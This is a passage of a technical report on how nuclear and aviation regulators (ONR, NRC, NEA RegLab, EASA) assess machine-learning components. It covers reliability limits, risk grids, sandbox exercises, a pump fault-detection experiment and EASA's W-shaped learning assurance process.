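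Bloomfield and colleagues found a more basic difficulty, which is that ONR's guidance does not make clear what each leg is supposed to prove. They give three possible readings:

- Each leg shows by itself that the software is fit for purpose.
- Production excellence shows this, and the independent checks concentrate on the weak points.
- Production excellence shows only that the developers worked well, and the independent checks show that the software is fit for purpose.

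The third reading is the easiest for developers of a learned component, since a careful team could satisfy the first leg with good records and procedures. However, it relies almost entirely on the second leg, where the evidence is weakest. ONR can ask less of one leg when the other is strong, but both must be sound.

### Limits on the reliability claim

ONR generally doesn't let a licensee claim a probability of failure on demand below about 0.3 for a computer-based system without a robust justification. A licensee can use the two legs to justify a lower probability. ONR thinks 0.0001 is the lowest that current techniques can justify for a single system. Demonstrating that figure at 99% confidence would take about 46,000 tests without a failure.

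If a licensee tries to avoid this work by using several learned components and claiming little for each, ONR limits the combined claim to a pfd of about 0.1. It warns inspectors to be wary of multiplying the individual pfds, because a common cause could make the components fail together. Suppose three models each respond to the same fault, and the licensee claims a pfd of 0.3 for each. If they failed independently, all three would fail together on 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of occasions, or about 1 in 37. Under ONR's limit, if the fault arises once a year, the licensee should assume that the main protection system will have to act about every 10 years, not every 37.

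Another ONR rule would affect the thermal-margin network. If a category A function needs diverse safety systems and one of them uses a computer, another should use no computer. The network would then have a non-computer trip beside it.

### The grid from three regulators

In September 2024, ONR published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024) jointly with the nuclear regulators of the United States and Canada. The paper describes principles for developers, licensees and regulators. It is neither a requirement nor guidance in any of the three countries, and one regulator's approval of a system would not commit the others.

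The paper sorts uses of AI into four regions by how much the AI does without people and how serious its failure would be. The examples for regions 3 and 4 come from the paper, and those for regions 1 and 2 are illustrative.

| | AI informs human decisions | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: a model helps engineers design a safety system | Region 4: a model optimises control and protection |
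| **Failure has minimal or no effect** | Region 1: a model summarises training records | Region 2: a robot cleans an office corridor |

The main difference between regions 3 and 4 is whether people have time to check the software's output before it takes effect. In region 3, engineers can check a proposed design before anyone builds it, although an error they miss could still be dangerous. Region 4 includes protection algorithms, which act before anyone can check their decisions, and the thermal-margin network would belong there. The sensor monitor that the US regulator considered in 2000 would probably be in region 3, because technicians could question its results before acting on them.

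Uses in the bottom row can still affect safety indirectly. Lee and White describe a model that uses maintenance records for a plant's turbine to select which tasks to drop. If it drops too many, the turbine may trip more often, and each turbine trip may cause a reactor trip. The protection system may then have to act more often, even though the model has no direct part in protecting the reactor.

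The grid does not quantify risk. According to the paper, no method currently exists to quantify the probability that an AI component within a system will fail. This claim seems too strong for a small model with well-understood inputs, since representative tests can put an upper limit on its error rate. It is much closer to true for a model that handles images or free text. The regulators suggest that confidence may have to come from the architecture around the AI, such as conventional equipment that limits its outputs.

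They also suggest that a licensee that wants an AI adviser in the control room could start with the existing standards for control rooms, software and equipment classification. The licensee would then list the features of the AI that those standards do not cover and find a way to manage each one.

### How Adelard grades the risk

ONR commissioned two studies from Adelard, both dated 4 March 2026. One is the study of AI's safety characteristics used in earlier sections, and the other is the *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026). Both are advice to ONR, not ONR policy.

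The route map extends the regulators' grid. Its first table grades relative risk by autonomy. The descriptions here are condensed from the companion study.

| Autonomy | What the AI does | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Presents information for operators to interpret | Low |
| Advice | Suggests actions that operators must actively accept | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within set limits, with some supervision | Medium |
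| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out complex actions across several systems | High |

The second table combines the consequences of a failure with the chance of noticing it.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable failures** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Undetectable failures** | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is undetectable here if conventional monitors and human supervisors would probably miss it until it affected other equipment. It may be a plausible but wrong answer, such as the thermal-margin network's overestimate at an untested input. That overestimate would be in the "high" box.

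Neither table includes the likelihood of failure, which is normally half of a risk assessment. Adelard left it out because it may be hard to determine. For example, nobody can easily estimate how often a model will receive inputs unlike those in its training data.

The two tables can also give the same model different grades. A model that advises operators during an emergency has a low grade for autonomy but could have a high grade in the second table if its bad advice is convincing. The route map says that advice can be high-risk but does not explain how to combine the grades. The cautious choice would be to use the higher grade.

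Having a person supervise a model does not necessarily reduce the risk. Adelard notes that organisations often add a human supervisor who mainly serves to take the blame when something goes wrong. A useful supervisor needs enough time and knowledge to recognise a bad output and enough control to prevent harm. If a licensee buys a model to save money by having less experienced staff do a job, those staff will be less able to spot the model's mistakes.

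### Justifying the system around the model

Adelard considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software. This is an expert judgement, not an experimental result. It is most convincing for complex inputs such as video, and the study makes an exception for the simplest applications, which might include a small network that can be checked against a simulation.

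For everything else, the licensee would have to justify the whole system, including the people and equipment around the AI. The study identifies three claims the licensee could make.

The first condition is that the plant can tolerate any output from the AI. For example, a model might adjust a pump's speed within a range where every speed is safe. As Adelard points out, a random number generator would also meet this condition. The licensee must therefore also show that the model is useful, because otherwise there would be no reason to accept the added complexity.

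The second claim is that something else, such as a conventional monitor or an operator, will prevent the AI's errors from causing harm.

The third is that the AI removes more risk than it adds. Lee and White give the example of AI that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed container in which workers handle radioactive material. The AI might damage the container, but that risk may be negligible compared with the benefit of reducing workers' radiation dose.

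This third claim suits the ALARP test well because the test already weighs risks against benefits, but the comparison needs at least a rough estimate of how often the AI will fail. A rough estimate may be enough for a glove box, where the harm is limited, but not for a reactor trip, where a small error in the estimate could outweigh the whole benefit.

Components that keep learning in service could normally use only the first claim. Adelard would limit them to uses where the plant can tolerate whatever they might do in future, because assuring them is likely to be infeasible in most cases. An existing ONR principle is also an obstacle. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that nobody should be able to alter a safety system's logic or data except through secure, strictly controlled maintenance arrangements.

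### Four stages of deployment

Adelard recommends that the industry start with simple, less critical uses and apply what it learns to harder ones.

| Stage | Type of system | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal safety risk | A chat assistant for operators or a tool that predicts maintenance needs | Showing that the AI cannot interfere with safety functions |
| 2 | Safety-related, but the rest of the system can limit the harm | An AI trip with a conventional system or an operator as backup | Showing that the backup will catch failures |
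| 3 | Safety-related and hard to monitor, but with tolerable consequences | A neural network whose decisions a simpler, rule-based model can veto | Showing that one model can reliably check another |
| 4 | Safety-critical, with tight restrictions | AI that acts only under effective human supervision | Keeping the AI useful despite the restrictions |

The AI trip is in stage 2, even though tripping a reactor is among the most important safety functions, because the backup limits the consequences if the AI misses a dangerous condition. False alarms would still shut the plant down unnecessarily, so the AI would need some assurance of its own. Without a backup, the same trip would belong in stage 4. Adelard accepts that AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical uses.

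The first stage also carries risks, because engineers might use a chat assistant to write part of a safety case or to generate software that later runs in the plant. If nobody checks the output properly, an error could have serious consequences even though the assistant never controls any equipment.

### What changed between 2021 and 2026

Adelard's 2021 study proposed three overlapping phases of work, lasting 1–2 years, 1–5 years and 3–10 years. On that timetable, the first phase, which consists mainly of research into gaps and methods, should have ended by mid-2023. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still in the early stages of that phase.

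The 2026 route map keeps the same durations. If they are counted from March 2026, ONR would accept the first AI components for low-integrity uses, a phase 2 goal, by about 2031. Phase 3, which includes general-purpose AI tools and critical systems such as AI in control rooms, would run from about 2029 to 2036. These dates are only a guide, because Adelard expects the pace to depend on how much the industry wants to use AI and how fast research progresses.

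In those five years, standards bodies published their first documents on AI in safety functions, the three regulators wrote their joint paper, and ONR tried out AI safety cases in a regulatory sandbox. Bloomfield and colleagues gave examples such as cranes, alarm systems and exploratory robots, while the 2026 studies also cover language models and their false but plausible answers.

In 2021 Adelard illustrated a scale of four "assurance challenge levels", which combined autonomy with the importance of the safety function. An alarm that detects possible faults in the reactor core was at level 3, and a fully autonomous protection system was at level 4. By 2026 Adelard no longer thought that discrete levels should describe how hard a system is to assure, because so much depends on the type of AI. This is reasonable, as a short decision tree and a large neural network could do the same job and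 the tree would be far easier to check. However, without the levels, licensees lose a simple way to look up how much evidence they need.

The regulator's position on continuous learning also became firmer. The 2021 study expected systems that learn continuously to need more frequent safety-case updates, and mentioned a ban as one simple solution. The 2026 studies treat such systems as mostly impractical.

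In 2021, Adelard found ONR's principles sound but thought the guidance needed more interpretation and a clearer explanation of its reasons. It suggested that ONR consider replacing the two legs with more specific claims about a system's properties, each with its own evidence. The 2026 route map repeats that suggestion almost word for word.

Adelard lists 11 topics for further research. It does this kind of research commercially, so its call for more is unsurprising, but some of the gaps are basic. The first topic is a survey of which uses of AI the nuclear industry wants.

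## What happened when regulators rehearsed reviews of learned components?

Since 2023, nuclear regulators have rehearsed several reviews of learned components with companies and researchers, though none of these exercises was a licensing decision. In the latest UK exercise, regulators found no basic reason why a simple frozen model could not meet the existing rules. But no exercise produced an accepted way to show how reliable such a model is. A fault detector that the NRC built for an experiment passed all 27 tests, then missed a fault that its designers had not originally planned for.

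Most of these rehearsals were regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies work through a realistic proposal before anyone applies for approval. Sefta and Smeatham (2025) stress in *International Regulatory Sandbox* that a sandbox is neither a shortcut through the normal process nor an endorsement of the technology.

| Exercise | Application | Participants | What they had to work with |
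|---|---|---|---|
| First UK sandbox, 2023 | Finding defects in plant structures; running a robot in a glove box | ONR, the Environment Agency, nuclear companies, Adelard and universities | Outline safety cases for hypothetical systems |
| Second UK sandbox, 2025–26 | Reading X-ray images of welds; measuring and sorting nuclear waste | ONR, three other regulators, four nuclear companies and outside AI experts | The companies' designs and accuracy targets |
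| RegLab, first cycle, 2025 | Spotting anomalies in live plant data | About 30 people from regulators, plant operators and technology companies | An outline safety case for a hypothetical system |
| US mock submission, 2025 | Diagnosing faults in a sodium purification system | Argonne and Sandia national laboratories and the NRC | A mock application based on a test facility |
| NRC pump experiment, 2025 | Detecting faults in reactor pumps | Four NRC researchers | Test results from a simulator |

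### Structures and a glove box

The first UK sandbox took eight months. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes how Adelard, with funding from an industry forum, wrote mock safety cases for the participants to criticise.

One case was for a model that would help inspectors find defects in structures before the structures fail. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, find about 90% of these defects. The model could recommend places to inspect, or it could be allowed to decide which places need no inspection. The second role is riskier because nobody would inspect the places it wrongly ruled out.

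Participants discussed how to introduce the model in phases, how people and the model would interpret varied data, how the safety case could remain valid after retraining, and what skills the staff would need. They favoured starting the model in an advisory role and gaining experience on equipment that is not important to safety. A licensee that moves a model to a new phase of operation should assume that the old training data is inadequate until the licensee can show otherwise. ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the main argument in a safety case for the most safety-critical structures.

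The other case concerned a robot that would process highly radioactive material in a glove box, work that technicians do by hand. Either a person would steer the arms while the AI resisted dangerous movements, or the AI would do the whole job under remote supervision. Participants discussed whether a licensee could claim a numerical reliability for the AI and decided that this was not possible at present. They noted that earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level had also failed.

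They therefore looked for ways to make the AI's reliability matter less. The main engineering change they identified for autonomous operation was to use a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault. A conventional program could also check each movement separately. They recommended freezing the algorithms, since a model that kept learning might conflict with licence conditions on plant modifications and operating instructions.

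ONR and the Environment Agency concluded from these discussions that, until better methods exist, the safety analysis should assume that an AI fails every time if its failure could have significant consequences. This rule is even more cautious than ONR's usual starting limit, a pfd of about 0.3. It is easy to apply, but it treats an excellent model the same as a poor one. It also conflicts somewhat with another suggestion from the sandbox, that many hours of industrial operation could support modest reliability claims for robots that contain AI.

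The two regulators say these findings are not formal positions. They noticed that the two applications raised very different issues and took this as a reason to regulate AI by general principles rather than detailed rules.

### Welds and waste

The second UK sandbox, which ended in March 2026, was more concrete because four companies brought uses they were actually considering. All of these uses were based on frozen models that perform one task. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes three systems.

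| System | What the model does | Target | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Finds defects in X-ray images and classifies them as acceptable or actionable | Detect 90% of actionable defects, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews every image with an actionable defect, but only a sample of the cleared ones |
| Sludge measurement | Estimates from video how runny radioactive sludge is | Get at least two out of every three drops right | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the storage container |
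| Waste sorting | Recognises specific items by sight | Keep the existing record of no misplaced waste; the model currently detects about 80% of the items | A gamma detector checks the radioactivity of the items that the model identified |

The weld target matches the current industry standard, and a model could meet it by finding every defect in a representative set of 29. However, a model that met the target could still miss 1 defect in 10, and the radiographer would be unlikely to find the ones it missed. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 welds have actionable defects and the model clears two of those 20. If the radiographer checks a tenth of the cleared images, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the two is only about 1 in 5. The safety case would have to rely on other layers of protection, as ONR expects.

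The developers train and test their models on images of each type of defect but none of normal welds, so their tests can't directly measure how often the models would send a sound weld for unnecessary review. ONR also notes that good manufacturing leaves few real defects to learn from, so developers may need synthetic images or data from other applications.

In waste sorting, the gamma detector should expose an item the model picked out by mistake. It might not find an item the model overlooked, because its stated purpose is to check the items the model identified. With detection at about 80%, the companies would need to show what happens to the other 20%.

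The reviewers concentrated on the same four topics for both the weld and waste systems: what the model must do, whether it does it, how to monitor and revalidate it in service, and how people would work with it. ONR reports "no fundamental reasons" why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. This result is modest because ONR had limited information, the developers of the sludge system had not yet created their training data, and in some of the uses the model did not play a significant role in the overall operation. The project also had the stated aim of accelerating the use of AI, and a government fund gave it money to do so. ONR does not treat the findings as a formal position, and separate teams would assess any real application.

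The UK's decommissioning authority estimates that automated sorting could save more than £400 million, which gives the companies a strong reason to continue. ONR plans to review progress with the companies in early 2027.

### Anomalies in live plant data

RegLab is an international sandbox organised by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body. Its members include regulators and technical organisations from the US, the UK, Canada, France, Japan, Korea and Spain. The first cycle considered an AI system that would monitor live data from many sensors and flag departures from normal behaviour. NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* lists four aims: detecting faults early, tracking the plant's changing level of risk, scheduling maintenance, and justifying running the plant closer to its operating limits.

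The last of these is by far the most demanding. If the system misses a fault it was meant to detect early, the plant still has its ordinary alarms and full safety margins. The same mistake is more dangerous if operators have already used the system's output to justify a smaller margin.

At a workshop in Toronto in October 2025, participants responded to this by insisting on diverse and redundant barriers. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), they suggested corroborating the AI's output with a rule-based program or a physics model, or using the AI only as a second opinion on conventional analysis. They also proposed independent checks of the data and tight limits to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on.

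According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants wanted the AI to give reasons an auditor could check, but concluded that explanations alone are not enough where the safety stakes are high. This seems right, since a system can explain clearly how it reached a wrong answer. Participants also recommended that working groups write guidance on subjects such as verification, the practical limits of AI and the skills staff need. The system was hypothetical, so the exercise shows where specialists agree but does not test whether their proposed barriers would work.

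RegLab's next workshop took place in Korea in May 2026, with about 40 participants from eight countries. They examined AI agents that plan maintenance and try to improve equipment reliability, both under human supervision and fully autonomously. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) gives no findings, but NEA promised to include them in a later public report.

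### A mock application to the NRC

The American exercise came closest to a real review. Argonne played the applicant, Sandia developed a way to evaluate the application, and the NRC took part. The slides *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, September 2025) describe the work.

Some advanced reactors use liquid sodium as coolant, and impurities in the sodium can block pipes. A purification system removes them with a "cold trap", which cools some of the sodium until the impurities come out as solids. Argonne's software diagnoses faults in such a system at its own test facility. It works in three steps:

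1. Engineers calibrate a physics-based model against training data and calculate the uncertainty in the sensors and the model.
2. In operation, the software compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions. A significant difference is a symptom of a fault.
3. The software combines the symptoms with the prior probability of each fault, meaning how likely the fault was before the symptoms appeared, and ranks the possible causes.

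For example, suppose that the measured flow is lower than predicted and there are only two possible causes. A faulty flow sensor has a prior probability of 2% and produces this symptom 30% of the time. A partly blocked cold trap has a prior probability of 0.5% and produces it 90% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.6% for the sensor and 0.45% for the trap, so the software ranks the sensor first, with a probability of about 57%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

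This model is easier to review than a neural network because most of its structure comes from physics. Its calibrated parameters should also have physical meanings that a reviewer can check, like the heating constant in the earlier motor example.

Sandia divided the evaluation into two steps. In the first, reviewers use five pillars and four maturity levels to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. At level 1, the applicant has not addressed the subject. The table summarizes the other three levels.

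| Pillar | What reviewers want to know | Level 2: basic | Level 3: systematic | Level 4: comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well does the model do its task? | Tested on a broad benchmark; low confidence | Tested on the specific task; medium confidence | Tested with end users; high confidence and strong estimates of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | Will there be surprises in service? | Some consideration | Significant consideration, which users are told about | Continuous testing |
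| Transparency | Is the model correct? | People have a rough idea of how it works | They have a useful idea | They have an accurate idea |
| Safety and security | Can anyone subvert the model or its infrastructure? | Known weaknesses and basic safeguards | Measured weaknesses and broad safeguards | Confidential, with high confidence in its integrity |
| Usability | Could it lead people to unsafe decisions? | Basic | Intuitive and well targeted | Intuitive and adapts to the user and task |

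In the second step, reviewers use the same pillars to examine how the AI affects the safety of the whole system. Vilim and colleagues point out that the best-performing model may not produce the safest system.

The levels would help an applicant find obvious gaps, but the slides do not set a minimum level for any use. The highest level is not always the safest. A display that adapts to each user, for example, could be harder to verify than one that always looks the same.

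### What the reviewers asked

When the NRC needs more from an applicant, it sends a request for additional information. The slides summarise the mock requests as 12 questions in three groups.

| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Method | How did the developers divide the data for training, tuning and testing? How well did the model perform on the test data? How did they verify the physics-based parts? |
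| Behaviour | How does accuracy vary with each input? What happens if a faulty sensor is removed? |
| Use in the plant | What performance is good enough for deployment? Are the uncertainty estimates well calibrated? How should the plant set the detection threshold? How should it set the prior probabilities? When does the model need recalibration? How does the software fit with maintenance procedures? How does it decide that a sensor is faulty? |

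Seven of the 12 concern use in the plant, and several of those are about choices that engineers make outside the learned part of the system. These choices can change the result. In the cold trap example, raising the prior probability of a blockage from 0.5% to 1% raises the trap's score from 0.45% to 0.9% and moves the trap to first place, with a probability of 60%, even though the sensor readings and the physics model are the same. An applicant who tested only the physics model would not have tested the effect of the prior.

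Vilim and colleagues concluded that developers should think about deployment while building the model, and that reviewers should pay close attention to deployment. They also found that applicants who know the criteria in advance can prepare a more thorough application.

The slides do not include the software's accuracy or whether it would have passed. They leave it to future work to derive the required accuracy from the AI's effect on system safety. Without that figure, reviewers can ask what performance is good enough but have no firm basis for judging the answer.

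The full report should contain more detail. Dennis described it as a planned research information letter, a non-binding NRC format, with evaluation options for a variety of uses. The team expected to publish it in early 2026, but the NRC still listed it as a draft in March, and it is unclear whether a final version has come out since.

### The pump experiment

For their own experiment in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) built two neural networks to monitor the recirculation pumps that drive water through the core of a boiling water reactor. All the data came from a simulator designed for training operators.

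The researchers chose seven of the simulator's 46 recorded measurements as inputs, using expert judgement and plots of how the plant responded to pump faults. The seven were reactor power and, for each of two pumps, the flow and the pressures at the upper and lower seals.

The first network, the detector, is an auto-associative network like the one in the NRC's 2006 report on sensor monitoring. It learned from about four hours of normal operation at full power, and it raises an alarm if its error in reproducing the readings passes a threshold. The second network, the classifier, then names the fault. It learned from 500 simulated examples of each of six faults (a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure in each pump), with severities from 0.1% to 50%. The classifier has no category for normal operation, so it will name a fault even if nothing is wrong, and it depends on the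 detector to screen out normal data.

In the final test, the researchers ran 27 one-hour simulations with faults of different types, severities and starting times. The system detected and correctly classified the fault in all 27. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 42.5 seconds. That is fast enough for planning maintenance but too slow for an emergency trip like the EPR's, which must be completed within 4.8 seconds.

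The researchers got this result only after doubling the detector's threshold. They had first set it at the largest error seen in normal operation, but this caused false alarms. A higher threshold makes small faults harder to detect. They appear to have made the change during the final test, in which case the 27 simulations were not a fully independent check.

### Why the detector missed the leak

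The researchers then simulated a seventh fault, a leaking tube in a heat exchanger. The detector could not distinguish the leak from normal operation. They trained a new classifier on all seven faults, using the same inputs. It performed worse than the original, and adding the leak interfered with its learning of the first six faults.

The choice of inputs made this likely. Each of the original faults directly affects at least one of the seven readings. A runaway changes a pump's flow, and a failed seal changes a seal pressure. A heat exchanger leak would more probably show up in something like the temperature or radioactivity of the cooling water, which the networks did not receive. If a leak does not change the seven readings, any model that uses only those readings must give the same answer with or without a leak, and a larger network or more training data would not help. The researchers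 would need to add a measurement that responds to leaks.

A conventional pressure alarm would miss the leak too, but its written requirement would make clear that it monitors only pressure. An "anomaly detector" can detect only what affects its inputs, but its name suggests that it will detect anything abnormal.

The score of 27 out of 27 is therefore good evidence about the six faults in the simulator but almost no evidence about other faults. The researchers had chosen the inputs with those six in mind and tested no other faults. More tests of the same kind would have made the score look stronger without revealing this problem. (The statistical standard for the weld inspection model requires 29 successes, so 27 out of 27 falls just short.) Asking what else could go wrong with the equipment, and whether any of the inputs would show it, exposed the weakness. An applicant would need to answer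 those questions with a hazard analysis before choosing the inputs.

Even for the six known faults, it is uncertain how well the result would carry over to a real plant. The simulated faults began suddenly, whereas a real seal may deteriorate slowly. The simulator's data was also probably cleaner than real sensor data. The detector had been trained only on full-power operation, so it might flag a routine power reduction as a fault. Villarreal and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend testing the models on real operating data.

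The NRC has continued this work. By May 2026, it was developing a possible framework for evaluating machine-learning models that monitor passive components, such as pipes, according to its slides (NRC, 2026). The framework would consider a model's autonomy, reliability and explainability.

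## How does EASA's approval route for machine learning work?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to approve a frozen model based on evidence about its data, training and behaviour in tests, since nobody can trace that behaviour to lines of code. EASA calls this learning assurance and has worked it out in more detail than the nuclear regulators have. But its guidance is not binding, and the current issue excludes software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. There is no clear public example yet of a learned function approved for use on an aircraft.

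### How aviation assures conventional software

Aviation engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. The worse the outcome, the rarer the failure has to be, and the more rigorously they have to develop the software. The targets in this table are for large aeroplanes.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
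| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | Below 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | Below 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | Below 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 |

DO-178C is the standard for software on aircraft. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent ED-12C. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept DO-178C as a way to show that software meets their regulations, although it is not law. The software level, like a safety integrity level, determines how rigorously developers must work, but nobody uses the software level to calculate how often the software will fail.

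Most of the objectives concern the chain from requirements to design, code and tests. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program displays landing guidance only if a runway is in view and the camera is working. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two with a different condition false each time.

Like other code coverage requirements, this one shows little about how a neural network behaves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, concludes that DO-178 and the related standards for whole systems are insufficient for AI.

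### From a landing study to proposed rules

EASA published its first AI roadmap (EASA, 2020) in February 2020. That year it also reported on a joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss company, of a neural network that finds runways in camera images and guides the pilot towards them. A second joint study in 2021 covered detecting other aircraft and running neural networks on aircraft hardware.

These studies fed into EASA's "concept papers", which tell companies what EASA is likely to expect. The first issue came out in December 2021 and covered only systems that assist people. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) widened the plan to more kinds of AI, and Issue 2 of the concept paper added systems that act under human oversight. EASA then began to write rules. The table gives the status of each document in December 2026.

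| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 1 | December 2021 | Guidance, replaced by Issue 2 |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | November 2025 | Draft rules |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

The NPA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the AI Act. The specifications are generic, and a second NPA is supposed to connect them to the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list more than a dozen texts to amend, including those on crew licensing, air traffic control and aerodromes. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a repost of EASA's announcement, gives 2026 as the date for the second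 NPA. However, a status paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September does not list it among the agency's recent work.

For now, applicants must comply with the EU's general aviation safety law, which applies whatever software an aircraft uses. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply to aviation through that law, much as they will apply to machinery through the Machinery Regulation. But EASA can already use the concept paper in an individual project, for example through a certification review item, a document in which EASA and the applicant settle an open question. A company that applies today should expect EASA to raise the objectives in Issue 2, though no law requires it to meet them.

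### Who decides, the pilot or the software?

EASA classifies AI by how much authority people hand over to it. The landing examples here are illustrative.

| AI level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI improves what a person perceives | It outlines the runway on a display |
| 1B | The AI helps a person choose what to do | It suggests abandoning the approach |
| 2A | The AI carries out tasks fixed in advance, and a person can override it | It steers along the centreline while the pilot controls speed |
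| 2B | A person and the AI share a goal and reassign tasks as they go | It takes over the speed when the pilot becomes busy |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | It lands a cargo aircraft while someone on the ground monitors the flight |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts with no human involvement | It lands the aircraft with nobody monitoring |

EASA has since added a level 0, for software that analyses information in the background and has no link to decisions.

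The AI level is separate from the software level, and EASA uses both to decide how many of its objectives apply. A display that only outlines the runway is at AI level 1A, but an error could be catastrophic if a pilot were following the display down through fog.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI at its present maturity any operational authority in safety-critical settings. It told the training magazine Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the only decision-makers. Taken literally, this would rule out the automatic decisions that EASA allows at level 2. The association also wants AI certified "to the same standards as any other system". Equal safety is a reasonable demand, but the methods can't all be the same, because some do not work on a neural network.

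### A second V for the data

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of the code, the system and the aircraft. EASA's process for a learned component puts two Vs side by side to make a W. The first V covers preparing the data, training the model and testing it. The second covers putting that model on the aircraft's computer and testing it there against the original requirements.

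In the W-shaped process, engineers test the network twice, once after training and again after converting it for the aircraft. Conventional parts of the same system still follow the ordinary V-shaped process.

The rest of this walk-through uses the example of a landing aid for a small aircraft. A camera in the nose takes a picture, and a frozen network marks the four corners of the runway. A conventional program uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a display shows this to the pilot, who can also see the runway through the windscreen. Suppose the safety assessment classes wrong guidance as a major failure, which makes this level C software. The objectives come from Issue 2, and the numbers are illustrative.

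### Stating where the network has to work

The team first describes the operational domain of the whole landing aid: daylight, at least 5 km visibility, paved runways between 20 and 60 metres wide, and distances from 3 km down to 300 metres. Aircraft designers have always done this, but less formally.

The team then writes a more detailed operational design domain for the network and the software immediately around it. This adds image properties, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, and records which conditions depend on each other. For example, a low sun might be acceptable behind the aircraft but not in front of it.

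The network's domain can be narrower than the aircraft's. If the network does badly on snow, the team can exclude snow, but the landing aid must then recognise snowy runways and withhold its guidance. Occasionally the team may want a wider domain. For instance, it may train the network on steeper approaches than any pilot will fly because this improves results on normal ones.

Accuracy requirements come from what the landing aid has to do. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a runway 30 metres wide and 3 km away takes up about 17 pixels, so each pixel represents about 1.8 metres. If the display must place the centreline within 9 metres at that distance, the network can be off by up to about 5 pixels. A tester can check this limit, unlike a requirement to "detect runways reliably".

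People with experience of landing systems and of machine learning should then review the domain. This step depends heavily on their judgement. If nobody thinks of closed runways marked with a large painted cross, later steps may not reveal the omission.

### What counts as enough data?

The data must also meet requirements. For the landing aid, these might be that each labelled corner is within one pixel of its true position, every image has a recorded airport, date and camera, and nobody can alter a stored image unnoticed. The developers must also be able to reproduce every operation they perform on an image, from cropping to colour correction.

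EASA distinguishes between completeness and representativeness. A complete dataset has examples from every part of the domain. One way to check this is to divide the domain into boxes and count the images in each. With 10 ranges of distance, 6 of sideways position, 4 approach angles, 5 times of day, 4 kinds of weather and 3 runway surfaces, there are 14,400 boxes. A collection of 100,000 images would average about 7 per box, and many boxes would probably be empty. Even if every box contained images, the check would not cover the scenery around the runway because, as EASA notes, nobody can codify every possible background.

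A representative dataset contains conditions in the same proportions as the aircraft will meet them. If 1 landing in 200 is on a wet runway in low sun, a representative set of 10,000 images has only about 50 such cases. Keeping the data representative therefore conflicts with covering rare conditions well. The team might add images of rare conditions to the training set, keep the test set representative so that it gives a fair overall error rate, and report results for the rare conditions separately.

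Next, the team splits the images into three sets: one for training, one for comparing candidate networks during development, and one for the final test. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should share no data point with the other two. This condition is weak for video, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. A network that had memorised one would do well on the other. Reserving all images of some airports for the test would be safer.

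The test images should ideally be real, with synthetic ones added for conditions too dangerous or rare to photograph. EASA makes an exception for networks that imitate a detailed simulation, which may be tested entirely on data from that simulation. The thermal-margin network discussed earlier would qualify, although EASA does not regulate nuclear systems.

### Training and the first round of tests

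Before training starts, the developers write down the network's structure, the training method, the starting values and the results they expect. They also have to explain which properties of the training software they rely on and qualify it accordingly. This is more flexible than the nuclear regulators' common position on software that generates parameters.

EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the network could perform in service than in development, but it concedes that these limits are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

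The developers choose among candidates with the second dataset, and EASA allows them to prefer a simpler network that is slightly less accurate, since it may generalise better and be easier to explain. They then use the test set to answer several different questions:

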